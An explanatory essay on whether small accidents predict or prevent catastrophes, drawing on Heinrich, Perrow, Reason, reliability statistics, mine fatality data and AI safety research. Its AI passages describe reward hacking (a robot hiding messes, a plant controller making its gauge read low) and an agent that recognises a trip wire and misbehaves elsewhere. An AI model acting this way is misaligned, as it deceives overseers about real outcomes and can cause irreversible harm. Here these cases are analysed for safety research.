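# Does preventing minor accidents teach us how to prevent catastrophic ones?

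## The claim that small accidents teach us about large ones

Safety engineers study small accidents partly in the hope of preventing large ones. The practice took its modern shape in American industrial insurance around 1930, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted a version of it in 2016. Large accidents are too rare to provide much data. Most refineries never explode, and most airlines go years without losing an aircraft, so anyone who waits for catastrophes to learn from will learn slowly and only after great harm. Cuts, jammed valves and wrong readings happen every week. If these small events have the same causes as disasters, engineers can study them to learn how to prevent disasters. Otherwise, a company can spend years reducing cuts without lowering its risk of an explosion.

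A minor accident is an unintended event whose harm is small and recoverable. A catastrophic accident is one whose harm is very large or irreversible. A near miss does no harm but could have if circumstances had differed slightly, as when a dropped wrench lands a foot from someone's head. A common cause is one that produces both minor and catastrophic accidents, depending on chance or circumstance. If a guard rail on a high walkway is loose, one worker may lean on it and grab a post in time, another may bruise a hip, and a third may fall over the edge.

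### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert William Heinrich was an assistant superintendent in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company. In 1929, in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he told an audience of actuaries that insurers' codes for the "cause" of an accident did not record causes. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and got hurt, the insurers would file the case under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. This helped them set premiums, but prevention engineers learned nothing from it. Heinrich wanted to separate the cause (a worker knowingly does something unsafe) from the accident (he collides with a fixed object) and the injury (he breaks an arm).

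The ratio depends on distinguishing accidents from injuries. Under this distinction, accidents can happen without injuring anyone, and each of them has a cause worth removing.

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this ratio as a triangle or pyramid ever since. The safety historian Carsten Busch, in *Book review*, traces the core of the book to a handful of articles that Heinrich wrote between 1926 and 1929. As Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich*, the word "major" misleads modern readers. Heinrich called an injury major if the case went to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and minor if it was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. By his own account, most of the major injuries were not even fractures.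 The original ratio therefore covers everyday workplace accidents, not catastrophes.

Nobody knows what data Heinrich had. The four editions of the book that he wrote differ both on where the figures came from and on what the 330 accidents had in common:

| Edition | What the 330 accidents share | Stated source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | "all have the same cause" | "a most interesting and absorbing study" |
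| 1941 | "similar", "of the same kind" | as in 1931 |
| 1950 | "of the same kind and involving the same person" | as in 1931 |
| 1959 | as in 1950 | "a study of over 5,000 cases" |

Heinrich explained none of these changes. Manuele, a safety engineer and persistent critic, tried to find the underlying records and could not. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a posthumous fifth edition, had worked from the earlier editions alone. The 5,000 cases are hard to believe because, with 300 no-injury accidents in every 330, more than 4,500 of the files would have to describe accidents that hurt nobody, and hardly any firm kept such files. Later accounts give other bases for the ratio. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* mentions around 1,500 organisations, while Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* says the book as a whole drew on 75,000 cases. Manuele thinks those 75,000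 cases (12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners) belong to a different Heinrich statistic, the claim that workers' unsafe acts cause 88 percent of accidents.

Heinrich himself seems not to have insisted on the ratio. In *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), Busch notes that Heinrich conceded in the 1941 edition that nobody would probably ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents, and that he gave a different ratio, 1 to 82 to 2,553, twenty pages later. Heinrich cared more about causes, and held that accidents which hurt nobody usually have the same main causes as major injuries. He thought prevention was misdirected when it worked mostly from major accidents, because the small ones were far more numerous and gave a factory the chance to act before anyone got badly hurt.

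The claim depends on the accidents being alike. Manuele imagines a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor, backs into an unguarded opening and falls to his death. Heinrich's ratio would have given him ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. Manuele means this as a refutation, and it is one if the ratio is supposed to hold for every kind of accident. The example also shows why Heinrich's ratio needed the condition that the accidents be similar. Falls from a tenth floor are almost never harmless and paper cuts are not fatal, so the two have very different ratios. Pooling every accident on a building site will very likely produce a triangle, simply because mild events outnumber severe ones, but the cuts at its base may have no connection with the falls at its tip.

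Many later users dropped the condition that the accidents be similar. Michael Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that he and his colleagues had noticed that the exposures that killed people had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. Belief in the triangle made it hard to persuade senior management of this, because managers across the industry thought that cutting minor injuries almost to zero would also eliminate deaths. Busch replies that nobody who kept the word "similar" in mind would expect fewer slips and trips to mean fewer refinery explosions. Heinrich still has defenders, such as the safety trainer Bob LoMastro, who thinks critics take Heinrich too literally and miss the larger point that some kind of warning precedes most big accidents. The two halves of the theory could be true or false independently,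 and *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a statistical study of more than 25,000 workplaces, lists them as distinct tenets: that the ratio exists, and that similar causes underlie mild and severe events.

### The AI version

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a list of research problems that became a standard starting point for technical work on AI safety. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design an AI system badly and put it to use in the world. The definition covers accidents of any size, from a broken vase to a citywide blackout.

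Their reasons for starting with small accidents, such as a knocked-over vase, were mostly about what makes for good research. Public debate had centred on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Chris Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of that debate "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper also argues that extreme scenarios can lead to discussions "that lack precision", and that researchers do better to frame accident risk around practical problems with the techniques they already use. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, records an interview from that summer in which Dario Amodei found the warnings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligence, thought-provoking, but wanted researchers to stick for the time being to the kinds of system that people had actually built. He described mundane failures,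 such as a speech recogniser that worked well on unaccented American speakers and terribly on everyone else. He hoped to draw "general lessons" from such cases about how machine-learning systems go wrong, so that researchers would be "better equipped to think about those scenarios" if the futuristic ones did arrive.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes a weaker claim than its reputation suggests about whether lessons from small accidents apply to large ones. Amodei and colleagues expected "the fundamental challenges discussed in this paper to become increasingly important" as AI grows more capable and takes on more serious jobs. They believed that the practical work was "likely to be robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", including long-term ones. In their conclusion they called small-scale accidents "a very concrete threat", worth preventing for their own sake and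 because they could reduce public trust in automated systems. They were more guarded about larger accidents, writing that the risk "is more difficult to gauge", but they called a forward-looking approach to safety "worthwhile and prudent". They did not claim that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones, or that a system with few small accidents is safe from large ones. They expected the same problems to recur at higher stakes, and they largely assumed that early work on them would still be useful.

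The paper offers part of an argument for this claim, and it resembles Heinrich's. It suggests that badly chosen objectives have general causes, rather than each being one designer's mistake to be fixed case by case. For instance, a machine usually perceives only part of the world it is supposed to improve, so its designers have to score it on an imperfect measure. This difficulty arises whether the machine is sweeping floors or running a power grid.

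*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designers reward it for an environment free of messes, and it can detect messes only by looking. It could earn the reward by cleaning up, but also by switching off its vision or covering messes with something it can't see through. Throwing a sheet over spilled coffee earns the same score as mopping it up, and takes less time. This is called reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

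Amodei and colleagues mention machines that control industrial processes several times but don't work through an example. A company might train a system to run a chemical plant and score it on how rarely a pressure reading exceeds the limit. The designers care about the pressure itself, but the score is based only on the reading. The system can throttle production to keep the pressure down, or it can find a calibration setting that makes the gauge read low, which reduces output less. As in the office example, the fault is that the score depends on what the system perceives, which the system can change.

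In the office, somebody lifts the sheet and tells the designers, who change the reward. At the plant, the first person to learn the true pressure may be standing next to the tank when it bursts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said in 2016 that developers could correct reward hacking in the simple systems of the time "without too much harm as part of an iterative development process", but that the problem might become more severe in agents that act over longer timescales. The paper also warned that machines with direct control of physical processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

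The robot and the plant controller would both be cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The harm from misalignment ranges widely in severity. At the minor end, a robot that has learned to avoid seeing mess, rather than to keep the office clean, ruins a carpet.

Only some kinds of repair would carry over from the office to the plant. The designers could take points away for throwing sheets over things, but that would do nothing for a pressure gauge. The paper proposes a more general repair, in which people occasionally inspect the office thoroughly, only those inspections count as the true score, and the robot learns which easily collected signals predict their results. The robot then gains nothing by hiding a mess, because doing so only makes a useful signal less reliable. The same principle would apply at a plant, where an engineer with a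 separate gauge could do the inspecting.

Other remedies in the paper seem harder to carry over from small accidents to large ones, and the paper acknowledges their limits. Developers can plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and shut the system down if it exploits it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and misbehave somewhere less obvious. Programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works because they know in advance the few things that can go wrong, but nobody could list all the ways an agent running a power grid might fail.

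### Three claims in one

"Small accidents teach us about large ones" can have at least three meanings, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind.

The prediction claim is that a low rate of minor accidents shows that the risk of catastrophe is low. On this view, a year without hidden messes is a reason to trust the robot's software with the chemical plant. One could test the claim by following many sites or systems and checking whether those with fewer minor accidents later had fewer catastrophic ones.

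According to the prevention claim, removing the causes of minor accidents also removes causes of catastrophic ones. For example, whatever stopped the robot from hiding messes would also have stopped the plant controller from fooling its gauge. The best evidence would come from removing a cause of minor accidents in some places but not in others and comparing how many catastrophes followed. Where catastrophes are too rare for that, it would come from investigating whether the same cause contributed to past ones.

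The method claim is that the techniques, tools and habits people develop on minor accidents will also work on catastrophic ones. The test is to take a technique that succeeds on mild failures and try it, unchanged, on severe failures or much more capable systems.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a mining company's managers neglect everything, its mines may have both more cut hands and more roof collapses than other companies' mines. The cuts would then predict the collapses, but handing out gloves would stop the cuts without strengthening the roofs. Fire investigators who learned to read burn patterns in kitchens can use that skill in a burnt-out warehouse, even if kitchen and warehouse fires have no cause in common and the number of one doesn't predict the number of the other.

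Heinrich's argument was about prevention and covered only accidents of the same kind. The managers Taubitz met had dropped that limit. An industry that expects deaths to disappear along with minor injuries will easily come to treat a low injury rate as proof of safety, which is the prediction claim. Amodei and colleagues relied mainly on the method claim. They also made a cautious version of the prevention claim when writing about general causes, but they did not make the prediction claim.

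## A simple model of when small failures carry information

We can work out when the three claims would hold using two numbers for each cause of accidents. Let r_k be the number of events, harmful or not, that result from cause k in a year, and let s_k be the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is the sum of r_k × s_k over all causes. The number of incidents a year is close to the sum of r_k, because almost every event ends as a near miss or a minor injury. The incident count therefore doesn't reflect how likely each event was to become a catastrophe.

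### Counting events and weighing them

Suppose that a chemical plant has only two causes of accidents. People slip, and gas escapes from pipes.

| Cause | Events a year (r_k) | Chance that one becomes a catastrophe (s_k) | Catastrophes a year (r_k × s_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Gas releases | 10 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 |
| Both | 1,010 | | 0.021 |

On average, the plant would have a catastrophe about once every 48 years. Gas accounts for 1 percent of the incidents but 95 percent of the risk.

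Better floors and shoes might halve the slips, which would cut incidents by 49.5 percent but catastrophic risk by only 2.4 percent. Halving the gas releases instead would cut incidents by 0.5 percent and catastrophic risk by 47.6 percent. A manager whose bonus depends on the incident count therefore has an incentive to prevent slips rather than gas releases. In this model, preventing minor incidents does help prevent catastrophes if the incidents are gas releases, but hardly at all if they are slips.

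The prediction claim can be even further off. A second plant with 500 slips and 20 releases a year has about half as many incidents as the first but nearly twice the risk (0.0405). The claim holds if the causes of slips and releases rise and fall together. For example, if slack management doubles both, incidents and risk also double, and ranking plants by incident count puts them in the right order of risk. Only data from real plants can show how often that happens. The model is little help in judging the method claim, because neither number measures whether a technique for preventing slips would also prevent gas releases.

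Heinrich required that the accidents be similar, which amounts to looking at one cause at a time. In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, the safety researcher Andrew Hale calls the belief that a company can prevent major accidents by studying minor ones "only partly true".

Hale advises safety staff to estimate s_k before considering r_k. They should sort scenarios by how bad they could get. Scenarios that can only end in minor injury should be tackled too, because minor injuries hurt and cost money. A common rough guide to severity is the energy a process would release if it went wrong. This guide stops being useful at a site where dozens of processes hold enough energy to kill. Dunlop explains in *Beyond the safety triangle* (2013) that Hale would look at how good the barriers are at such a site.

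### Defences that fail together

Barriers largely determine s_k. Suppose a gas release at the plant explodes only if three barriers fail. The detector misses one release in five, the shut-off valve sticks one time in ten, and the spark-proof equipment lets gas ignite one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of the others, all three fail in 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/500 of releases, as shown in the table.

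Over fifty years the plant would have about 500 releases. The detector would miss 100 of them, the valve would then stick in 10, and one of those 10 would lead to an explosion. For each explosion there would be about nine near misses in which only the last defence held. These near misses deserve much more attention than the 400 releases that the detector caught. If a plant has three in one year, its detector and valve are probably in poor condition, even if the total number of releases looks normal. Precursor analysis in the nuclear industry builds on the same idea.

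Multiplying failure rates is accurate only to the extent that the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

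Even a small shared weakness makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that in 1 percent of cases a power cut disables all ten layers at once, and that otherwise they fail independently about 9 percent of the time. Each layer still fails about 10 percent of the time, so an engineer who tests them one by one will not notice the problem. But all ten fail together about once in a hundred cases, which is a hundred million times as often as if they were independent. Adding an eleventh layer on the same power supply would not help, because the same power cut would disable it too.

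Near misses would not reveal the weakness either. With these numbers, exactly nine of the ten layers fail in about four cases in a billion. The catastrophe would almost certainly happen before the first near miss. Near misses are much rarer when defences fail together than when they fail separately, so an absence of near misses can mean either that the layers are very good or that they all depend on the same thing.

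Shared weaknesses are common. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami. Mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to all three without the O-rings, the rubber seals. Having three engines protects an aircraft if one wears out, but not if mechanics make the same error on all of them.

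Software engineers have tried to get around this by having separate teams write separate versions of a program. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviews experiments in which this made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000, but they actually both fail on 1 in 200.

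Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for training AI systems to behave as their developers intend. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest methods are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, they all assume that judging an answer is substantially easier than producing it. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it doesn't estimate how often the methods would fail together, but it does give a reason not to multiply their failure rates as if they failed independently.

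### What a clean record proves

Most companies have never had a catastrophe, and a clean record is some evidence of safety. If each trial has probability p of going wrong, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which is about 5 percent when np is 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence.

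Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for the new keyhole operations. The rule works for n above about 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct may still have a true injury rate as high as 3 percent.

The rule needs many years of data to put a useful limit on the rate of catastrophes. Ten years without an explosion puts a plant's upper limit at 0.3 explosions a year, which is too high to be reassuring. The imaginary plant in the table, with its real risk of one catastrophe in 48 years, has about a four in five chance of getting through any given decade without one. To show that a plant's rate is below one catastrophe in a thousand years, its owners would need 3,000 years without one, or one such year at each of 3,000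 similar plants.

Harmless incidents on their own don't tighten this limit, even though there are many more of them. If the plant has 100 gas releases in ten years and none explodes, the chance that a release explodes is at most 3 percent. At ten releases a year, that allows up to 0.3 explosions a year, the same limit that ten years without an explosion gave. A plant with more releases gets a tighter limit on s_k but has to multiply it by a larger r_k.

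The rule also requires the trials to be independent, a condition Winkler, Smith and Fryback state when they give the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. For example, a thousand runs of the same program on the same input amount to one trial.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result in a different way. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for a time t without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for at least as long again without failing is one half. Regulators often ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. For a 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run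 without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Anyone who is confident after a shorter test is relying mostly on something other than the test.

Fixing faults as they turn up has the same limit. The frequent faults tend to be found first, and the rare ones stay in. In data from one command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs that follow the incident log therefore remove causes in order of r_k, highest first. The log can show very few incidents while all the rare causes, some of them possibly severe, remain.

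Engineers now have enough computing power to simulate enormous amounts of running time, which has eased part of the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this but still thought their basic message valid. After a billion simulated hours, they thought, the main worry is whether the simulator resembles the world and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a fail can be trusted.

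### New causes and growing stakes

A clean record covers only the conditions in which people collected it. When a new cause appears, the record contains no events from it. Suppose the plant starts storing a chemical that overheats once in a hundred years on average, and half of these events cause a catastrophe. This adds 0.005 catastrophes a year, almost a quarter of the old total, and no one could have predicted it from the plant's records. The incident log will probably contain no overheating events for decades afterwards.

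A period without failures can help create a new cause of failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a fault called bursting in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run a machine. A controller would work smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. During the smooth period, its inputs had varied too little to keep its model of the machine accurate, so the model drifted. Each quiet hour made the next slightly less safe, so an engineer who treated those hours as independent trials would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

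An existing cause of failure can also become more dangerous without becoming more frequent. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might delete the wrong files 1,000 times a year. If one deletion in a million leads to catastrophe, these mistakes contribute 0.001 catastrophes a year, as many as the slips. Suppose its owners then put it in charge of hospital records and power stations, and the chance rises to one in 10,000. The same 1,000 mistakes now contribute 0.1 catastrophes a year. Williams and Yampolskiy make this point about autonomous weapons, where they think the added danger comes from the harm a malfunction could do, not from new kinds of malfunction.

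Engineers in older fields cope with novelty by changing trusted designs a little at a time and building in margins. A bridge that has carried twice its normal load, for example, can probably carry its normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software mostly lacks such margins, because programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than under measurable strain. A program that has survived heavy use may therefore still fail under light use.

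Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how far past success justifies trusting a method, a question close to the method claim. If a way of building software has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. This assumes that the next project resembles the last ten, and they knew of no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. If a technique has worked on ten weak AI systems and is about to be used on a much stronger one, one in twelve is probably too low an estimate of the chance of failure, given only that record.

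### Normal accidents

In the model so far, each catastrophe grows out of one event. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the worst catastrophes often don't happen that way. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory is about accidents in which several failures, each trivial alone, combine in a way nobody had foreseen.

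Perrow held that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to normal accidents. Dulac and colleagues define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, leading to sequences of events that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. When a system has both properties, people don't understand what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow argued that accidents in such a system are bound to happen eventually, which is what he meant by "normal", even if they are rare.

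The model can account for this if each combination of failures counts as a separate cause. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all those combinations are harmless, and nearly all have never occurred, so the incident log has no record of them. This weakens the prediction claim, because knowing that single failures are rare does little to identify which combinations are deadly. The prevention claim is a little stronger, because if a part never fails, no combination that includes its failure can occur.

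Perrow doubted, however, that the usual means of prevention would help, because added safeguards are also parts that can interact. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow's theory most strongly challenges the method claim, because skill at repairing valves and retraining operators does not help much with an interaction that nobody has imagined. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be bad enough.

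Perrow's theory fits parts of the accident record poorly. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in more than sixty years. Perrow rated manufacturing and mining as less prone to accidents, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many. Perrow also admitted that knowing how often systems failed might have influenced the ratings. These objections are serious, although the nuclear weapons example is weaker than it looks because, by the 3/n rule, sixty years without an accidental detonation only rule out a rate above 5 percent a year.

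Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but wrong to treat them as fixed, because engineers choose them. Engineers can also do better than adding safeguards, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. In the model, this lowers s_k for every cause that acts through the material, including causes nobody has thought of. Lifeboats work in a similar way, as Dulac and colleagues note, because a shipbuilder can provide them without predicting everything that might sink the ship. Measures like these seem to be the best available answer to the problem of new causes, and they depend little on counting small accidents.

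Some accidents happen without even a small failure. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a brief spurious signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines. The signal was normal, and the software responded to it as its specification required. Leveson and colleagues stress that every component did what its designers had specified. A log of component failures would therefore have been empty until the crash.

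### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason was more hopeful about learning from small events. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he developed the Swiss cheese model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each defence as a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

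The holes have two sources. Active failures are the mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, such as nurses or control-room operators. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers have built into the system, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where the mosquitoes breed.

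Latent conditions are the strongest argument for the prevention claim, because a single one can weaken several defences at once. Suppose understaffing at the chemical plant doubles the number of gas releases and doubles the failure rate of all three defences. Releases go from 10 a year to 20, and the chance that one explodes goes from 1 in 500 to 8 in 500, so explosions become sixteen times as likely. Hiring enough staff would reverse the whole increase. But the plant's incident count would rise by only 1 percent, because most incidents are still slips, so the example also counts against the prediction claim.

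For the method claim, the model supports Reason's approach to investigation, asking how and why the defences failed rather than who blundered. He regards near misses as "free lessons" that can expose a trap before it hurts anyone. If investigators learn from a harmless drug mix-up that two labels look alike, that lesson also applies to a fatal mix-up, because the labels are the same in both cases.

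### The reply from high reliability research

In response to Perrow, researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that seemed to contradict his theory. These organisations handled dangerous technology under time pressure, yet had almost no catastrophic failures over several years. The researchers called them high reliability organisations. In Reason's summary, their most important feature is probably a shared preoccupation with failure. Staff expect errors, rehearse recovering from them, and treat a small error as a sign of a problem in the system instead of just fixing it and moving on.

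If these habits kept the carriers and control centres safe, both the prevention claim and the method claim have much more support. Leveson and colleagues doubt that the research shows this. The researchers chose organisations for their good records and then studied their habits, which can't establish that the habits produced the records. The systems were also less tightly coupled than they appeared. Air traffic control splits the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. During the studies, the carriers were on peacetime exercises and could call off flying in bad weather.

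The high reliability researchers wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The technology was also old and stable. In the model, this means that the list of causes was nearly complete and s_k hardly changed from year to year, so small failures were about as informative as they can be. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. The high reliability findings are therefore good evidence about mature, well-understood technologies but weak evidence about new ones.

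Even in a stable organisation, s_k can rise gradually. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal that the two schools describe different periods in an organisation's life. At first people follow the procedures, and small failures stay small. Years of success then make them complacent, and each department adopts shortcuts that depart from the written rules. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires the departments to coordinate closely, which they can no longer do. For example, if a crew stops testing the shut-off valve, the number of logged events doesn't rise, but the next gas release is more likely to explode.

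## Minor injuries and workplace deaths

American mines are a good place to test the prediction claim because federal law requires them to report deaths, injuries and some kinds of events that hurt nobody. In *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

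*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presented the same data to mining companies and put the total at 772 deaths. Most of these miners died in accidents that killed nobody else. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, but it counts as one fatal year, the same as an accident that killed one worker. The results are therefore about ordinary fatal accidents, and evidence on disasters has to come from elsewhere, such as chemical plants and airlines.

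### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore compared each mine's deaths in one year with its less serious events in the year before. Without this lag, an explosion that killed one miner and injured ten would count as ten injuries predicting a death. They also tried lags of a few months, but each period had too few events for any kind of injury to predict deaths.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a death are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, which for rare events is almost the same as doubling the chance.

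| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio for a death, per extra event | Same, allowing for hours worked and the other events | Events per 200,000 hours before a year without a death | Events per 200,000 hours before a year with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Lost-time injury | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.70 | 3.62 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.87 | 1.44 |
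| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.18 | 1.21 |

Suppose a mine has a 1 in 300 chance of a death next year. Going by the simple odds ratios, one disabling injury this year would raise that chance to about 1 in 45. In the model that adjusts for hours worked and the other events, it would rise to about 1 in 220.

Most of the difference is probably due to the size of the mine. A mine with 1,000 workers has more injuries and more deaths than a gravel pit with five, even if its managers are just as careful. In the fuller model, doubling the hours worked multiplied the odds of a death by about 1.7. Size is a good predictor of where the next deaths will be, but a mine's size can be known without injury records.

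The adjustment may go too far. Hours and injuries rise together, so a model that includes both can attribute some of the injuries' predictive value to hours. Moore and colleagues treat the two sets of odds ratios as upper and lower bounds.

The injury rates already account for hours worked, and they suggest that some real difference remains. Mines had about twice as many lost-time injuries per hour worked before a fatal year as before other years. Reportable events without injury differed the most, by a factor of almost seven.

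Some of that gap may reflect the type of mine. Almost half of the mines dug sand and gravel and a fifth dug coal, but the models did not adjust for what a mine produced or whether it was underground. About three quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. A gravel pit has no roof, so a mine that reports roof falls is probably underground, and underground mines may be deadlier for other reasons.

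Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 events without injury would match the effect of one disabling injury. They seem to have added 8 percent for each event. Odds ratios multiply, however, so 25 such events would be enough (1.08 to the power of 25 is 6.8).

The odds ratios don't fit the triangle either, because a lost-time injury raised the odds of a death by less than an injury without lost time. The pattern was clearer when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the total number of days injured workers missed or spent on restricted duty. Mines with more than 100 such days had 17 times the odds of a death that mines with none had, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with 1 to 16 days were no different from mines with none after the same adjustment. Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several on the same data, which tends to make a pattern look stronger than it is.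 Still, the severity of a mine's injuries seems more informative than their number.

They also expect a mine that reduces its lesser incidents to have fewer deaths, though they can't say how many fewer. Their data don't establish this, because they compared mines as they were and did not observe what happened when somebody removed a cause of minor injuries.

### Whether injuries and deaths share causes

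Moore and colleagues listed the ten most common causes at each level of severity. Five of them show how much the causes differed (a dash means that the cause was not among the ten):

| Cause | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Lost-time injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | – |
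| Slips and falls | 10% | 3% | 25% | – |
| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | – | 46% | 34% | – |

Handling materials, which includes lifting and carrying, caused almost half of the disabling injuries and a third of the lost-time injuries, but hardly any deaths. Gloves and training in lifting might greatly reduce a mine's injury count without preventing any deaths.

Per injury, disabling injuries were still the strongest predictor of deaths. Part of the reason may be that haulage and machinery together caused 39 percent of disabling injuries and 48 percent of deaths. The rest may come from a mine's general features, such as how dangerous its work is or how good its managers are.

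Manuele, the critic who looked for Heinrich's records, argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning in the record of minor events. In these mines, for example, haulage caused roughly 220 deaths but fewer than 100 of the 22,140 reported events without injury. Truck drivers must have had far more narrow escapes than that, but mines did not have to report them, as they did unplanned roof falls and fires that burned for more than half an hour. There may therefore have been warnings at the mines that never reached the national database.

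Studies disagree about whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. In 2004 Wright and van der Schaaf compared accidents and near misses on UK railways and, according to Yorio and Moore, found that the causes were much the same at low and high severity. *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, a Finnish study of national figures, supports the view that the causes differ, but its conclusion is based on trends rather than an examination of individual accidents.

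*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things…* (2024) describes a 2015 study by Bellamy that may explain some of the disagreement. Bellamy compared safety barrier failures in fatal and non-fatal serious accidents in the Netherlands involving the same type of hazard. Every cause of the fatal accidents also occurred in the non-fatal ones, but in different proportions. Among explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36 percent of the fatal accidents and 13 percent of the others. Because the non-fatal accidents were also serious, Bellamy's results support learning from serious injuries more than from cuts and bruises.

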